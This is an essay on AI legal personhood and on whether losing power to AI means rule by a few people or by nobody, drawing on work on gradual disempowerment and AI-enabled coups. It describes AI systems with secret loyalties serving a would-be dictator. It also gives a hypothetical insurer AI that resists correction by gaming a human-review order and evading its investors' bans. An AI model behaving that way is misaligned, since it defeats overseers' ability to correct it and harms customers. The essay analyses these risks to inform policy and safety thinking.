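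*Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. It argues that current AI systems do not qualify as legal persons, but that future ones might if they developed interests that matter morally, or if recognizing them would benefit society. The second condition could in principle justify recognizing an AI system that feels nothing, much as the law recognizes companies because they are useful.

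Critics doubt that the benefits would outweigh the harms. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* warns that personhood for AI could protect AI companies from liability and entrench the political power of AI developers. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* argues that human rights and dignity would suffer if courts let AI systems gain legal rights through Bayern's method.

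An A-corp's legal personhood could protect people from liability. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 in assets and an owner with limited liability causes $5 million of damage. The owner loses the company, and the victims recover at most 2% of their losses. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if those owners underfunded a company or used it to hide fraud. Owners who ordered the wrongful act and anyone who negligently built the AI system would also be liable. If courts applied these rules firmly, the A-corp's public register could even make it easier to find the people responsible. If they did not, owners could use A-corps to take large risks at other people's expense.

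The worry about liability is most persuasive where some person could have prevented the harm. Where nobody could have, holding the owner liable may compensate the victims, but it will make future accidents less likely only if owners respond by using AI less or choosing it more carefully. For this reason, Arbel and colleagues want to penalize the AI agent itself. Such penalties would work only if the agent's goals depended on the money it stood to lose.

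*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that AI systems with legal personhood could create more value as company managers than as tools, and that the law should consider dropping its requirement that managers be natural persons. Efficiency is a reason to change the law, but a company can already get much of the benefit if its human directors routinely accept an AI system's advice.

### Legal persons and holders of power

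A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, such as property rights or contractual duties. A holder of power must be able to make things happen. A dormant company with no staff or money is a legal person but has almost no power. A smuggling gang may control a whole port without being a legal person.

The same is true of AI. Bayern points out that the software in charge of an LLC need not be intelligent. It could just reorder drinks for a vending machine when stocks run low. The LLC would have the legal power to buy drinks, but the program would fail the tests that Lazar and Abizadeh use, because it has no goals and no alternatives to choose among. Conversely, the AI buyer is not a legal person, but the glove maker depends on its decisions, and a law denying AI personhood would not change that. Utah has such a law and still allows software to choose acne treatments.

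Laws against AI personhood do not necessarily stop an AI system from using a company's legal rights. The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* calls this "legal personality by proxy". In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person and the software only determines what it does. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to regulate who or what can control a company, as Delaware does by requiring human directors. Even under that rule, a human director could approve whatever the software proposed.

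Legal standing can still change how much power an AI system has. With a company's bank account and contracts, it can hire people, rent computers and sue a supplier, so LoPucki has good reason to expect a company to make dangerous software more dangerous. But the company's assets also give courts something to freeze or confiscate, which is the kind of control that Arbel and colleagues hope A-corps will provide. Whether an A-corp would give an AI system more power overall depends largely on how often courts and regulators used that control.

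## Whether individualism turns the loss of power to AI into rule by a few people

A company whose AI systems hire staff, buy supplies and sue debtors no longer needs most of the people who used to do this work. If only persons hold power, it is tempting to conclude that the power those people had must have passed to the few who remain. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only persons hold power.
2. When AI systems replace an organization's workers and officials, those people lose the power they had in it.
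3. The organization can still do everything it did before.
4. So the people who remain, such as owners and leaders, now hold the power that the others lost.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because some of that power may now belong to no one. Ruling this out requires the further premise that some person always has power over whatever an organization does, and individualists have no special reason to believe that. When an AI system replaces one of the insurer's claims handlers and no director hears of the cases it decides, it is doubtful that anyone has the handler's old power.

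A person can also lose power without another person gaining it. In Bayern's LLC with 1,000 powerless members, the founder gives up power that none of the members receives.

Writers on AI often pass over the possibility that people lose power and nobody gains it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that the debate tends to focus on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans. The first alternative it raises is that AI systems receive the power, which still assumes that someone or something must receive it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists power concentration separately from "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Enfeeblement could weaken owners and leaders as much as anyone else, and nobody has to gain from it.

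### Losing power when nobody gains it

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach who decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, has power over them but does not dominate them.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
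- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization.

Bales mainly asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it. Bales accepts that one party's gain in domination must be another's loss, since nobody can dominate without dominating someone. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may also be able to do much more.

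The same distinctions help with the reverse question, whether people can lose power without anyone gaining it. If domination requires an agent who dominates, as Pettit thinks, people cannot be dominated unless someone or something has power over them. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement do not require such an agent. Bales compares a large number of AI systems, each taking a few resources, to locusts that strip an area of vegetation. If locusts eat a farmer's crop, the farmer can no longer feed a family, but neither the swarm nor any single locust has power over the farmer. Bales also suggests that AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens. He mentions both possibilities only in passing, because his subject is AI systems that seize power.

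Under Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, humanity would still have influence over civilization if a single human dictator decided everything on a whim, because a human would be exercising that influence. Nearly everyone would be dominated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a few people will rule from the claim that humanity may lose its influence to AI. Both outcomes would be bad, but under this definition they cannot occur together.

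There is some evidence on a much smaller scale that AI can leave people worse off without seeking power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. The most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

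Claude may not have wanted anything from these users, so by Abizadeh's test it may have gained no power over them. The users may not have lost power either. Sharma and colleagues measure what happens to people rather than what they are able to do, and a user who sent a message Claude wrote could still have written a different one.

### A leader who needs nobody's help

The strongest argument for expecting rule by a few people is that AI systems that do exactly what a leader tells them could free the leader from needing other people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who wanted to seize power in a country used to need the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a head of state could replace these people with AI systems openly loyal to one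 person. They also worry that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government then buys, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Suppose a president's coup needs 20 commanders, any one of whom can stop it by refusing. If each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace ten of the commanders, the chance rises to about 35%. If they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders watch one another, so they would probably refuse together or not at all. Even then, a president has reason to fear them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot antagonize its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so.

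The same reasoning applies to companies. If OpenAI's workforce had been obedient AIs, its directors would probably have succeeded in removing Sam Altman in 2023.

In these cases the individualist is right that a few people gain power, but that conclusion doesn't depend on individualism. Defenders of the group-agent view would also say that the president holds the power, as they do of a founder whose staff go along with everything. The conclusion does depend on the AI systems obeying the president, who could be wrong to expect that they will. By dismissing the human soldiers, a leader also loses the people who could have stopped the AI systems from disobeying.

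### Owners who cannot steer

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a coup or an AI rebellion. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because they need people's work and cooperation. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by taxes on AI profits.

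Competition could weaken the owners of companies. A firm that checks its AI systems' decisions closely will tend to be slower and more expensive than one that does not. Suppose ten insurers have equal shares of a market, and only one insists on human review. If it grows by 5% a year and the others by 10%, its share falls from 10% to about 4% after 20 years. The owners of the other nine become richer, but they do not gain control over what their AI systems do, and any who started checking would fall behind too. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for cases where people keep their wealth but lose influence over the economy.

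They support this with an example from Millidge. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that wealth does not guarantee power. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example does not support the idea that everyone could lose power at once.

Politicians could be in much the same position as owners. They might keep the right to decide while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) similarly predicts that people will keep their votes and formal authority while power moves to "optimization processes". But a process that favours no outcome cannot hold power in Abizadeh's sense, so it would be more accurate to say that people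 lose power and nothing gains it. In Sahoo's simulation, giving people ways to contest decisions delays the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, and are not evidence about how quickly real institutions decline.

One might object that competition has always limited what owners can do. A wheat farmer cannot set the price of wheat but still runs the farm. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition has so far pushed firms towards serving people, because people are both their workers and their customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If AI systems did most of the work and people had little to spend, firms might do better by selling to one another. Governments could prevent this by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them,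 and Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem from the economy to politics.

### Whether people would fight back

People may resist losing power to AI more than the scenario suggests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out most of what sociologists know about protest and conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organize than the weavers were. Countries would also differ, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

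Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, which could happen before such AI exists. The prediction of disempowerment might then turn out to be false because people believed it and acted to prevent disempowerment.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and uprisings, but expect them to lose their force once AI systems can replace strikers and predict unrest. The Luddites' revolt does not refute this, since Jedlička concedes that its direct impact was often short-lived. But *Gradual Disempowerment* lacks an account of timing. A strike can still hurt a company that needs human workers, so people who see the danger early have both a reason and the means to resist. Jedlička makes resistance seem likely but gives no way to estimate whether it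 would succeed, and accepts that people might still end up disempowered.

### A test of redirection

Nobody can settle yet which of these futures is more likely. But one can examine a particular organization without first deciding whether companies, offices or AI systems hold power, by asking three questions:

- Could the people who remain redirect or stop the organization?
- What would it cost them?
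- Would rivals punish them for it?

The test resembles Lazar's condition of effective control but also considers what people would lose by exercising that control. People who hold any of the three views can use it, since they can agree on what people are able to bring about even if they disagree about whose power it is. An organization could also run the test as a drill. The insurer's investors might order human review of every refused claim for a month, then check whether it happened, what it cost and how many customers left. A month's trial would probably understate the losses from a permanent change, because customers take time to leave.

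Suppose AI systems now fill every post at the insurer and only the investors remain. The table shows how the order might turn out in different circumstances.

| | The AI workforce is obedient | The insurer is locked in competition | The AI system resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the investors redirect the insurer? | Yes | Yes, but not the industry | No, though they may be able to close it |
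| What does it cost them? | A little profit | Many customers, and perhaps the insurer | The whole insurer |
| Do rivals punish them? | Hardly | Yes | This makes little difference |
| Who has power over how customers are treated? | The investors | The investors at this insurer, perhaps nobody across the industry | The AI system or nobody |

If the insurer has an obedient workforce and weak competition, human review might cost its investors $2 million out of a yearly profit of $100 million, which they can easily afford. No employee can refuse to carry out the investors' decisions, so if there are only three investors, those three people rule the insurer.

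Now suppose the AI workforce is just as obedient, but customers compare prices online and a third of them leave when review makes their policies more expensive. The investors still have power over the insurer, although using it may ruin them. They have much less power over what happens to customers in general, because those who leave will go to insurers that don't review refusals. The investors of all the insurers may not have this power jointly either, because each might wait for the others to move first, as the professor's students might. A government that could require every insurer to review refusals would have the power that the investors lack.

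Finally, suppose the AI system pursues low payouts whatever the investors say. When they order a person to review every refusal, it offers one dollar on each claim it would have refused, so that none counts as refused. When they forbid this, it finds another way, and nobody else knows how to run the insurer. Individualists can say that the AI system holds the power or, if they don't count it as an individual, that nobody does. They can't say that the investors rule through it.

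Individualism therefore implies rule by a few people only when AI systems obey those people and competition leaves them some choice.

### Why limits on owners are not enough

If a few people control an obedient workforce, the familiar limits on owners and officials make sense. A government could break up a dominant company, or require several people to approve any important order. It could also insist that AI systems in the army refuse illegal commands, as soldiers should. These measures work because identifiable people give the orders.

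They do little for the insurer locked in competition. If a court removed its investors, the new ones would face the same rivals and the same prices. To help, a rule has to bind all the competitors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI, but warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the more companies will gain by evading them. A country that adopted the rules alone might also fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and think they would depend on international coordination.

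If an AI system resists correction, restricting the investors could make things worse, because they are the people trying to correct it. Research on making AI systems accept correction would help, and so would a staff who could still run the insurer without the system.

These remedies can also work against one another. An AI system that never resists its owner gives the owner more power. Breaking up a dominant company limits its owners but creates more competitors, which may leave each company less able to keep people involved. A government strong enough to hold back every company would be a more attractive target for a coup. Someone who assumes that a few people must be in charge is likely to notice only one of these dangers.

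### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Castro, citing that report, writes that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

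Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

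All of them say they want humans to stay in charge, but this leaves open which humans. A dictator with an obedient AI army would not have handed society over to AI, so a warning against a handover does not rule out this kind of rule. Amodei's demand for democratic processes does rule it out.

EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) identifies a more important difference, between surrendering authority and becoming unable to exercise it. A company can promise never to surrender its authority to AI, but that promise would not prevent the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody surrenders authority but each firm checks its AI's work a little less each year.

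Amodei also distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it perform particular tasks. His examples of tasks, according to Axios's account in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. The distinction is clear for the car, since the passenger still chooses the destination, but less clear for the insurer. Settling one claim is a task, but an AI system that settles 10,000 a month without anyone checking them largely determines how the insurer treats its customers.

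Amodei said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. But a company that did this alone would be in the same position as the insurer that insists on human review. Anthropic's directors could slow their own company, but that would not slow OpenAI or Google.
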